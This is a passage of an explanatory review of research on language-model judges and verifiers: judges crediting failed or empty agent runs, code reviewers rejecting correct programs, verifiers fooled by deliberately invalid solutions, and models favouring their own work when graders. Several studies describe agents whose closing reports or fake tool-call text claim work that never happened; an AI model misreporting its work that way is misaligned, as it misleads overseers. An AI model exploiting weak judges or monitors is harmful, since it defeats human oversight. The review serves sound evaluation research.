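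The first step probably works because the model can't fit its expectations to a run it hasn't seen. Fox and colleagues took the same precaution with their lists of facts from clinical consultations. The method depends on the model being able to describe success correctly. Most models can do this for a task like finding the cheapest phone case, but on the finance questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, writing its own solution first gave it a wrong standard to grade against.

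Better detection also helped agents that received the judge's feedback as they worked. On the web tasks, an agent completed 45% of tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. On the robot task, the arm finished the whole task in 24% of attempts without a judge. The ordinary judge lowered that rate to 16%, while the two-step judge raised it to 32%. With the ordinary judge, more attempts were half finished, but the judge then too often reported nothing left to correct.

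### Credit for work that doesn't exist

A judge can give credit when there is no work to assess. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 42 models on up to 233 tasks, many of which required the agent to leave a finished file in its workspace. A language-model judge supplied all or part of the score in 4,096 runs. During trials, the researchers noticed that the judge sometimes rewarded empty outputs, so they wrote rules to flag positive scores that had little evidence to support them, such as those given to runs in which the agent had written no file. The rules flagged 182 cases. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read the full record of each and found the score unsupported in 143.

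| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated itself until it ran out of space, leaving the task incomplete | 86 |
| The judge mistook the reference answer in its rubric for the agent's answer | 26 |
| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call, but no tool ran | 20 |
| The output was incomplete or garbled | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time | 4 |

One task required a model to identify the disease that killed the author of a pictured book and save the answer in a text file. The model wrote text that resembled a command to create the file, with the correct disease in it. The command never ran and the file didn't exist, but the judge gave full marks. In another case, a model reported that a table contained no anomalies. The judge's rubric listed two, and the judge credited the model with finding both. A reference answer usually makes a judge more accurate, but the judge can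 also mistakenly attribute that answer to the model.

The 143 cases are 3.5% of the judge's scores. This is a minimum for its unsupported passes, because the rules selected only runs with conspicuously little evidence and would have missed a wrong answer in a properly written file. The audit examined only positive scores, so it could not measure false alarms. The final decision also came from another language model, though human experts' scores on 100 runs gave it some support. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first judge's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.098, and the corrected scores by 0.049.

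The first judge may not have ignored evidence in all these cases. It received the final files and a summary of the agent's steps, while the second judge received every step. The summary may not have shown that an agent spent most of its run repeating itself. But the first judge also had the list of files, so the summary's gaps don't explain why it gave full marks when a file was missing. Most of the cases (124) came from small models running on a single graphics card with limited memory for text, and only 19 came from the 30 commercial models.

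### Faults in plain view

Programs allow a stricter test because a program's text determines whether it has a given fault. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 500 tasks, each with a complete C program and one property to check, such as whether the program always ends or ever writes outside its memory. Formal verification tools had established the answers, and half of the programs violated the property.

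In one run of the test, the models passed 1,069 faulty programs and raised 148 false alarms. They gave about 3,500 verdicts on faulty programs and about 3,500 on correct ones, so the false-pass rate was about 31% and the false-alarm rate about 4%. Bayer and colleagues call the false passes false negatives. The input was complete and included no confident closing message from an agent.

Results varied widely by model and program length. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 92% of the violations and cleared 98% of the sound programs. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model specialized in programming, cleared nearly as many sound programs but detected only 39% of the violations. Violations were harder to detect in longer programs. Qwen3-32B detected 90% of them in programs of up to 25 lines but 32% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Even Opus detected only 78% in the longer programs.

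Bayer and colleagues used Opus to sort the missed violations by cause. In 44%, the tested model's reasoning never covered the input that triggers the fault. In another 27%, the model found the fault but dismissed it. For example, one program reserves 40 bytes of memory and writes 41. Devstral 2 calculated both numbers, wrote that the extra byte would not cause a crash, and called the program acceptable, although the question was whether every write stayed within bounds. The percentages are approximate because Opus was one of the 14 models under test and the researchers reviewed only some of its classifications.

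Flagging a program also takes more work than passing it, because the model has to find an input that breaks the program. It can pass a program after a careless search that finds nothing. More searching should therefore reduce false passes. The main results come from models with reasoning turned off. Turning it on raised Qwen3-32B's detection of faulty programs from 57% to 78%, and the model passed sound programs as often as before. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained nothing from reasoning.

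### When the judge hears only the worker's side

Another model can do part of the judge's searching. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and then argued for its solution. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. In a second version of the test, a critic that had read the solution also said whether it agreed, and why.

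When the judge saw only the solver's defence, it was more likely to accept the solution, whether right or wrong. For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false alarms stayed about the same. A good critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail. The first critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

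On the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. With a critic present, the judge did less checking of its own and treated the critic's objection as another opinion to summarize. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the critic helped mainly among the more capable models, so general ability could also explain the pattern.

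### The clash with the withholding experiments

The judges of C programs had the whole program and the web judges had the screenshots, yet many of them still passed failed work. This seems to contradict the experiments that withheld the source, which suggest that judges err because they lack evidence. In those experiments, judges did little better than chance without the document and much better with it.

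Separating false alarms from false passes resolves part of the contradiction. When Gemini checked single claims, having the document reduced its false alarms more than it improved detection, and on news summaries detection fell slightly. Nearly all the failures in this section are false passes, the kind of error that evidence did less to reduce.

Checking an agent's run also differs from checking a claim against a document, where a judge looks for a supporting passage. To check a run, the judge has to work out what should have happened, then find where in a long record something else happened or nothing did. Judges did better when given information that narrowed the search, such as the single fact about the faulty code in the bug-test study or the numbered list of steps in Mohammadi's prompt.

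Advani's result with the task specifications doesn't fit this account. Those judges could compare the list of expected actions with the record, but even the best one ranked a false success as more likely to be a failure in only 63% of pairs. The runs were longer than Mohammadi's, the judges were older than many of the agents, and the tool results may have been cut short. Repeating the comparison with a current model and complete tool results would show which of these mattered.

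## False alarms: correct work that is rejected

The judges of agent runs mostly tended to approve. Other judges reject a large share of work that researchers know to be correct, sometimes even when the judges have everything they need to check it.

### Correct programs that code reviewers reject

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python functions met a written description. The functions came from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). Each of the more than 700 tasks paired a correct solution with a version that had a known bug. The models read the description and the code but couldn't run anything. Jin and Chen count correct code as "positive", so their false negatives are false alarms and their false positives are false passes.

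The shortest of their three prompts required only a yes or no. The second also required a brief explanation. The longest required a verdict and then, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows the share of correct MBPP programs that each judge rejected.

| Judge | Yes or no only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 74% | 88% |
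| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 56% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 92% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 61% | 48% | 74% |

No judge passed more than about 11% of the faulty programs on this benchmark. False alarms were less common on the other two benchmarks, but every judge rejected more than a fifth of the correct programs with every prompt.

GPT-4o changed the most. Between the shortest and the longest prompt, its false passes on MBPP fell from 19 to almost none, while its false alarms rose from 184 to 451. Its Youden's index dropped from 0.60 to about 0.12. It already caught nearly all the faulty programs with the shortest prompt, so being stricter helped very little.

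Both longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer in order, so the explanation could not affect the verdict. Asking for an explanation seems to have made some models stricter, perhaps because an instruction that begins "If your answer was NO" suggests that there is a fault to find. These results don't show what happens when a judge reasons before it decides.

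Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that judges gave for 4,190 false alarms. In nearly half, the judge claimed that the algorithm was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the judge added a requirement that the description didn't contain. In 13%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and in 12% it misread the description. Judges rarely complained about style or speed.

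Some of the added requirements may be reasonable. For example, a judge might reject a program that finds the largest number in a list because it crashes on an empty list. The task description never mentions empty lists, but many human reviewers would raise the same objection. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a benchmark's solution may reflect only one of several valid readings of the task. But that can hardly explain rejecting 88% of correct programs.

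A judge this strict can also reject faulty programs for the wrong reason. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o's explanations named the right kind of bug for 71% of the faulty MBPP programs it rejected. GPT-4o also graded these explanations, so the figure is approximate.

Jin and Chen then built a filter that checks the judge's rejections. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. If the original passes and the fix gives the same or worse results, the filter changes the rejection to a pass. If the original fails and the fix passes, the filter keeps the rejection. If both fail, the judge reviews the program again with the failed tests included, for at most two rounds.

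With the longest prompt, the filter cut the average false-alarm rate across the five models from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP. False passes rose by at most 2.5 points. But the filter relies on the benchmark's own tests, which the correct solutions should pass, and a team with good tests can run them directly instead of asking a judge. For a team without tests, the benefit would depend on how good the GPT-4o tests are.

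### Objections without a counterexample

Mathematicians have a similar problem with Lean, a program that checks proofs. It can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, used Qwen3.5-122B to judge whether formal statements matched the originals in ordinary mathematical language. It flagged 78 of 143 graduate-level statements as unfaithful, 40 correctly and 38 wrongly.

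Che and colleagues don't report how many of the 143 were faithful. At least 40 were not, so at most 103 were, and the 38 wrong flags imply a false-alarm rate of at least 37%. Over all 1,487 statements the model judged, most of them textbook exercises, the rate works out at about 20%. The judge may do worse on graduate-level mathematics because it can't determine the correct formal statement, much as GPT-4o struggled to grade answers to finance questions it couldn't answer.

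Che and colleagues also ran an automatic search in Lean that flags a statement if it finds a counterexample, a contradiction among the assumptions, or an assumption that the theorem doesn't need. It flagged eight of the graduate-level statements, seven of them correctly. When only counterexamples and contradictions counted, it flagged 47 statements in the full collection, and its results differed from the human labels on two. Both statements are false when n = 0, so the labels are probably wrong.

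A search that has to prove its objections rarely raises a false alarm, but it found only 8% of the unfaithful statements, even with the unneeded assumptions included. Most of the rest were true and consistent statements about the wrong thing, which no counterexample can expose.

### Correct values that the judge has to work out

When an agent calls a tool, it fills in values such as a date or a product number, and some correct values never appear in the conversation. In one test case, a user asked for an image of a man in a red dress, and the proposed call set the image quality to "high". The user hadn't mentioned quality, but the tool's description gave "high" as the default, so the value was correct.

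In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges accept correct values that do not appear in the conversation as readily as those that do. The judges were five language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and two systems that return only a probability. The researchers set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of all correct values in a benchmark. Every judge therefore had the same overall false-alarm rate, 20%, and the comparison shows which kind of correct value was rejected more often. The derivation gap is the acceptance rate for correct values that appear in the conversation minus the rate for those that do not.

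One cause of the gap is missing text. The judges received only the first 1,000 characters of each tool result, because deployed systems often shorten long results this way. In a car-rental case, the correct vehicle number appeared almost 3,000 characters into the search results, and all four judges that Ma and colleagues tried on the case rejected it. For correct values that this shortening hid from the judges, the gap was 56 to 81 points.

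Missing text can't explain why judges rejected defaults, because the researchers removed no text in that benchmark and the judges could read the default in the tool's description. The gap for defaults was still between 14 and 51 points. Accuracy doesn't justify the rejections either, since 77% of the default values in the benchmark were correct, compared with 75% of the values visible in the request.

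Ma and colleagues then tried two additions to the judges' input on 142 correct defaults. The first, a line that restated the default and listed any related words in the request, changed acceptance by at most about six points. The second was text from another model, which read the request and the tool's description without seeing the agent's value, and wrote down what the value should be and why. With this text, four judges accepted between 73% and 88% of the defaults.

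The judges had the same facts in both cases, but only the second text said that the default applied to this request. This is the clearest evidence that a judge may reject correct work because nothing in its input states the expected answer. The researchers chose the 142 defaults because the second model had said they applied, but the results were similar for all 185 correct defaults in the benchmark.

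The stated value seems to matter more than the reasoning behind it. When Ma and colleagues replaced the explanation with one sentence giving the expected value, the largest judge told right values from wrong ones in this benchmark about as well as it had with the explanation. None of the seven judges was a leading general-purpose model, and stronger models may be better at working out the value on their own.

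### Checking programs that reject every solution

Ordinary programs can also mishandle defaults. In a DNA-analysis task, the tool's description said that an optional setting defaults to "insertion". Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a program to check solutions to the task, but the program treated a missing setting as empty and rejected four of nine valid solutions. The model had tested the program first, but every correct solution it tried specified the setting.

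The case comes from *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which measures how well models write verifiers. The model gets the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the task, and writes a program that should pass every valid solution and fail every invalid one. Yin and colleagues ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks. Of these solutions, 1,566 were valid, including some that did the task in unusual but permitted ways. The invalid ones included deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

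All 19 models wrote verifiers that were better at failing invalid solutions than at passing valid ones. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote verifiers that passed 67% of valid solutions and failed 95% of invalid ones. The averages across the 19 models varied by type of task.

| What the verifier checks | Valid solutions passed | Invalid solutions failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 79% | 86% |
| The state of a database or app | 28% | 85% |
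| Changes to code | 40% | 91% |

Crashes and time-outs account for some of the valid solutions that didn't pass, but for every model most were outright rejections.

The last column overstates the verifiers' ability. In records from nine of the models, 88% to 96% of the false alarms came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, valid or invalid. Such a program has a perfect detection rate but a Youden's index of zero.

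To find out why, Yin and colleagues read the code of selected verifiers, mostly written by GPT-6 Astra. For 16 of them, they traced the false alarms to a condition that the task doesn't impose. One task asked for a bug fix in Django, a toolkit for building websites. To protect the test files, the verifier rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, but Django keeps ordinary code in files with that name. All four valid solutions changed one of these files, so the verifier rejected them all. The model had tested the verifier on a correct fix, but that fix was in a different file, so the verifier accepted it and the test didn't reveal the mistake.

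More tests of that kind wouldn't have helped. Another correct fix in the same place would also pass, and the program could reject an invalid fix for a good reason or a bad one. The model needed to try a correct solution that differed in a way the task allowed. Yin and colleagues recommend this but didn't measure how much it helps. The ban on those files had no benefit here, since a second verifier by the same model, written without the ban, accepted all four valid solutions and still rejected all ten invalid ones.

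In eight of the 16 cases, the model had tested only solutions that the unnecessary condition allowed. In the other eight, the model never saw its program pass a correct solution and submitted it anyway. One of these programs rejected nine valid solutions to a banking task because they looked up the customer's past disputes, which the rules allowed. The model had used up its 20 test runs before it could complete its check. Yin and colleagues picked these cases to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

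### Too many alarms in an education product

In a company, unlike in a benchmark, someone has to read each false alarm. MagicSchool provides AI tools for teachers and school pupils, and uses judges to look for problems in the tools' output, such as excessive praise, factual errors or poor responses to signs of distress. Analysts read what the judges flag and decide whether the product needs to change. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed this process.

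Over six months, about 140,000 of the judges' 2.5 million verdicts were failures, and a second judge confirmed only 6% of those failures. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product hadn't got worse.

Rohlfs and colleagues argue that as a product improves, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are remaining failures. If one response in 1,000 has a particular fault, a judge with that rate raises about ten false alarms for every real failure. The company also runs many judges. If 21 of them each had a 1% false-alarm rate and erred independently, about 19% of faultless responses would receive at least one flag.

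The team changed 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of fault. Most now run the same judge several times, up to five, and flag a response only if every run rejects it. The team also picked the judge model separately for each fault and rewrote most of the rubrics to flag only clear failures. The old rubric for excessive praise could flag a response for three praising phrases in a short passage, so it flagged warm but useful feedback. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching. The team also gave nine evaluators stricter wording about the most important failures.

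The team measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases and on 570 examples of severe failures that it had written for the purpose.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that the team's audit upheld | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (49%) |
| Severe failures caught by the weakest evaluator | 73% | 100% |

The fall in the number of flags is too large to be measurement noise. It is less certain that the evaluators still catch the important failures. The team tuned them on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the results, and it rejected settings that missed too many of the severe examples, so the 100% detection rate partly reflects that selection. The severe examples are also deliberately obvious. For one fault there were only 12, and a perfect score on 12 examples is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Nobody measured how many moderate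 failures the evaluators now miss under the more lenient rubrics.

The audit has weaknesses too. The team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier flags but checked all the later ones by hand, which may explain part of the rise from 24 to 43 real failures. Of those 43, 30 were responses that broke off or were badly formed, so the audit provides little evidence about subtler faults such as weak teaching. The report is also inconsistent about 20 flags for incomplete answers, which are listed as false alarms in the main text but as real failures in a table caption. If the caption is right, 72% of the later flags were correct.

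A company's account of its own system can show that a problem arises in practice and which changes made the workload manageable, but not how many failures the system misses. This is especially true here because MagicSchool keeps the full rubrics and severe examples private. Rohlfs and colleagues say their trade-off would be wrong for a system that screens messages before pupils see them.

### When judges pass and when they reject

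The judges in two of the code studies mostly made opposite errors, although both groups had the complete program. Bayer and colleagues' judges mostly erred by passing faulty C programs, while Jin and Chen's judges rejected correct programs far more often than they passed faulty ones. To fault a C program, a judge had to find an input that made it violate an exact property. Jin and Chen's judges worked from a description in ordinary language, so they could object by adding a requirement or simply asserting that the logic was wrong. The programs they judged were also short, which probably made real bugs easier to spot. Judges may therefore pass too much when faults are hard to find, and reject too much when they can object without proving anything.

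Ma and colleagues got the same judges to accept wrong values and reject correct ones by changing the text around the value. They showed the judges 59 wrong values with the passages from the agent's full history that contained them. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of these values, while the largest judge accepted only two. In another test, they edited the written explanation to name a wrong value. On two of the three benchmarks, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points.

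These judges tended to accept a value if their input contained matching text and reject it otherwise, whether or not the value was correct. This tendency could also help explain some of the false successes that judges pass, since the agent's closing message contains the result the customer asked for.

Checking programs, too, sometimes err towards acceptance. On tool-call tasks, eight of the 19 models in VerifierBench wrote verifiers that were better at passing valid solutions than at failing invalid ones. Yin and colleagues discarded 35 tasks from an existing benchmark because its checker counted skipped tests as passes. A single program can make both errors. The DNA checker that rejected solutions for leaving out the default also passed an invalid solution with an extra call, because it checked that the six expected calls were present and rejected extra calls only if they used an unexpected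 tool.

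## Self-preference: judges grading their own work

Developers often use the same model to produce work and to judge it. For example, a coding agent writes a change and then reviews it, or a company has its customer-service model grade its own replies. If a model is more lenient with its own work than with equally bad work from other models, error rates measured on other models' output don't apply when it judges its own.

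*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided the best-known early evidence of self-preference. It reported that GPT-4 could recognize its own text, and that the better a model recognized its own news summaries, the more it favoured them. This suggested that judges favour their own work because they recognize it.

A judge can also pick its own answer for reasons unrelated to authorship. The answer may be better, in which case a fair judge would pick it too. Or the judge may be unable to tell which answer is better, as often happened with the finance questions that judges couldn't answer themselves. If it votes at random, it picks its own wrong answer half the time. Anyone who looks only at these cases will see that the judge often votes for its own mistakes, but not that it might have voted just as often for another model's.

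### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this kind of uncertainty. They took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to a reference model's answer, according to an answer key, a set of tests or other models acting as neutral judges. The judge compared the two answers, and the researchers recorded the probability that it would vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that had also lost to the reference, and repeated the comparison. For each question x, the measure is

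Δ(x) = s(x, own answer, reference) − s(x, other model's answer, reference)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. If several other models had also lost on a question, the researchers averaged over them. They ran every comparison in both orders.

An invented example with three questions shows the effect of the subtraction.

| Question | Vote for its own losing answer | Vote for another model's losing answer | Difference |
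|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | −5 |
| 3 | 66% | 50% | +16 |
| Average | 62% | 55% | +7 |

The judge votes for its own inferior answers 62% of the time, but only 7 of those percentage points depend on whose answer it is. Without the control, a researcher would report only the 62% figure.

The result tables cover 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset. On average, the judges gave their own losing answers 39.5% of the vote, only 2.9 points more than they gave other models' losing answers. The excess was statistically distinguishable from zero in 28 of the 54 combinations, when about three would be expected by chance. In 21 others it was zero or negative.

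| Judge | Task | Vote for its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Programming | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
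| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The paper's headline figure, 89.6%, is easy to misread because the abstract attributes it to the results that remain significant, while the introduction attributes it to the judges' uncertainty. The tables fit the introduction, since 89.6% is the average relative reduction over the 50 combinations other than the news summaries. That average counts any excess below zero as a reduction of more than 100%. Because the figure is an average, it doesn't mean that nine tenths of every judge's self-preference is an illusion. For Llama 3.3 70B on general knowledge, the reduction was 64%.

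Larger models tended to keep more of the effect. On general knowledge, the excess for the Qwen 2.5 models grew steadily from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion.

On news summaries, the subject of the original claim, the rerun found the opposite of self-preference. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave other models' losing summaries about 18 to 23 points more of the vote than their own losing summaries. This doesn't show that they are biased against themselves, because the replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's even though they also lost. GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, so there was also no independent answer key. Still, the rerun doesn't support self-preference on that task.

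A judge may also favour a wrong answer because it rates that answer as correct. A model that rates B as correct will choose B whoever wrote it, so a replacement that answers C is a poor control. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer. Averaged over maths, programming and general knowledge, the excess was 8 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, 12 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Agreement with the final answer therefore doesn't explain all of the self-preference in these larger judges. The smaller effects were less stable, and several changed sign depending on how the researchers chose the replacements.

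Roytburg and colleagues also compared the votes' entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when a vote is split evenly. Judges that were uncertain about their own losing answers were about equally uncertain about other models' (a correlation of 0.85). They take this as a sign that the votes depend more on difficulty than on authorship. But a 60% vote and a 40% vote have the same entropy, so entropy can't show which way a judge leans.

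When five judges reasoned step by step before voting, the excess was smaller in 11 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen 2.5 14B on maths, however, it rose from −3 to 18 points. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions were not identical, but reasoning evidently doesn't reliably remove self-preference.

### Gold judges, and why a coin-flipper looks biased

An earlier control compared the judge with a panel of unrelated models. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 vote on which of two answers was better, and called the result the gold judgment. Their self-preference score is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate of those answers under the gold judgment.

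Comparison with the gold judges removes a false impression of self-preference in one case. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, which was higher than the 50.0% Llama gave them on the same pairs but lower than the gold judges' 54.5%. Human annotators agreed with the gold judgment 74% of the time on 100 pairs from two Llama models, so the gold standard is imperfect.

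The score is misleading when the judge is incompetent. Suppose the gold judges prefer a tiny model's answers in 8% of comparisons, and the tiny model, acting as judge, picks at random. It picks its own answers about 50% of the time, so its self-preference score is about 42 points even though it has no preference. Chen and colleagues reported almost the same score, 41.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and 2.1 points for the 14B version. They advised developers to use larger judges on the grounds that they are less biased.

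Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the same data with their swap, and the order of the two models reversed. The 0.5B model gave its own losing answers 49.8% of the vote and other models' losing answers almost the same share, as random voting would. The 14B model gave its own losing answers 9.2 points more than other models' losing answers.

A competent judge can also hide its self-preference from the gold-judge score, because two kinds of error cancel out. Roytburg and colleagues split the difference into two terms:

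score = (1 − a)·u − a·(1 − v)

Here a is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer should win, u is the judge's average vote for its own answer when that answer should lose, and v is its average vote for its own answer when that answer should win. If a = 0.5, u = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the score is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, because the undeserved votes the judge gives its own answers equal the deserved votes it withholds from them.

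Chen and colleagues also tested whether style plays a part by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style. The score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version, so the judges may have been responding to their own phrasing. But if the rewriting also made the answers more alike in quality, the gold win rate would have moved towards 50%, and the score of a judge choosing at random would have fallen too.

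### Answers of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a fair judge has no reason to favour its own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 requests from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. A model counted as choosing its own answer only if it did so both times.

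Yang and colleagues subtracted a baseline from the share of pairs in which this happened. The baseline was the share of pairs of other models' answers, also of equal quality, in which the judge chose one designated answer both times.

| Judge | Own answer chosen both times | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
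| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three scored near zero. A score near zero can mean that a judge is inconsistent rather than fair. Llama 3.2 3B almost always changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, so it had hardly any stable preferences to measure.

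Yang and colleagues say that the subtraction removes both the effect of order and a judge's general taste in style, but the formula doesn't support the claim about style. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. It doesn't measure which styles the judge prefers. A model that writes long answers and favors them when judging would get a high self-preference score whether or not it recognized any of them as its own.

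Answers count as equal in quality based on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini. Human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. If the two scoring models undervalue something that LongCat does well, some of LongCat's votes for its own answers are correct. The study therefore shows that many judges differ systematically from the benchmark when their own answers are involved, some by favoring those answers and others by disfavoring them, but it doesn't show that the judges recognize the answers as their own.

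### Choices without a writing style

A rewritten answer may still carry traces of its original author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by giving the judges no model-written text. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 sets of 20 story ingredients, chosen from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple classifier identified the right model for 50.7% of the sets, compared with 10% for guessing.

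The same ten models then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had chosen each set. Seven rated their own sets higher, on average, than the other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the widest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best.

To separate these explanations, Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates how generous each judge is, how good each model's sets are, and how much higher judges rate their own sets than those two factors predict. With all ten judges included, the estimated excess was 0.18 points. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, it was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06).

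Because a result that depends on dropping two of ten judges deserves some suspicion, the researchers also analysed all ten, letting the effect differ from judge to judge. They again found no average self-preference in blind judging. The effect varied between judges with a standard deviation of about half a point, so individual judges may still favour their own work or mark it down, as in the study by Yang and colleagues.

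The judges may also have been unable to recognize their own sets, since a signature that a classifier can find across 300 sets may not be detectable in a single set. The experiment fits the view that judges favour their own work only if they have some sign that it is theirs.

### Telling the judge whose work it is

Chae and colleagues then told the judges whose work they were rating, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs of sets that it had rated almost equally when it didn't know who made them. Each pair had one set from the judge and one from another model. The judge rated every set again under two labels, "your own selection" and the work of "another language model", and the researchers repeated each rating three times. The labels didn't name any model because a model's reputation can also affect scores. In an earlier study that Chae and colleagues cite, several judges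 gave higher scores when they saw the name Claude.

A set labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than the same set labelled as another model's. All ten judges showed this gap. Who had actually chosen the set made no measurable difference to its score. Compared with their blind ratings, six judges raised sets labelled as their own and lowered sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised sets labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered sets labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered those labelled as its own by less.

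The researchers repeated the test on 90 research proposals after another model rewrote them in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and its novelty and excitement scores by about as much, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The label may have raised some scores and lowered another because it called up expectations about what AI-written or self-written proposals are like, though the experiment can't confirm that.

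### Criteria that a program can check

Stories and proposals have no right answer, so nobody can say which of the labelled scores was wrong. Pombal and colleagues measured errors directly by using criteria that a program can check. Twelve models graded their own and one another's work on two benchmarks. IFEval has requirements such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, where the judge had to say whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests.

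Their measure is the ratio from the earlier refund example:

ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own output / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' output

Each rate counts only criteria that the output actually failed, so a judge doesn't get a high ratio just because its own outputs are good. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family.

On the programming tests, eight of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for the open model GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. On IFEval, 11 judges had a ratio above 1, but for most of them the margin of error included 1. GPT-5's ratio there was 1.47, with a margin of error from 0.48 to 2.53.

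Despite its ratio of 20, GPT-5 rarely passed a failure by any model, since it gave the right verdict on 97% of the programming tests. A judge that passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' would also have a ratio of 20, but it would still catch 90% of its own. The ratio can grow even as a judge makes fewer mistakes, because better judges pass fewer of other models' failures, and that rate is the denominator. Turning on reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, and its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6.

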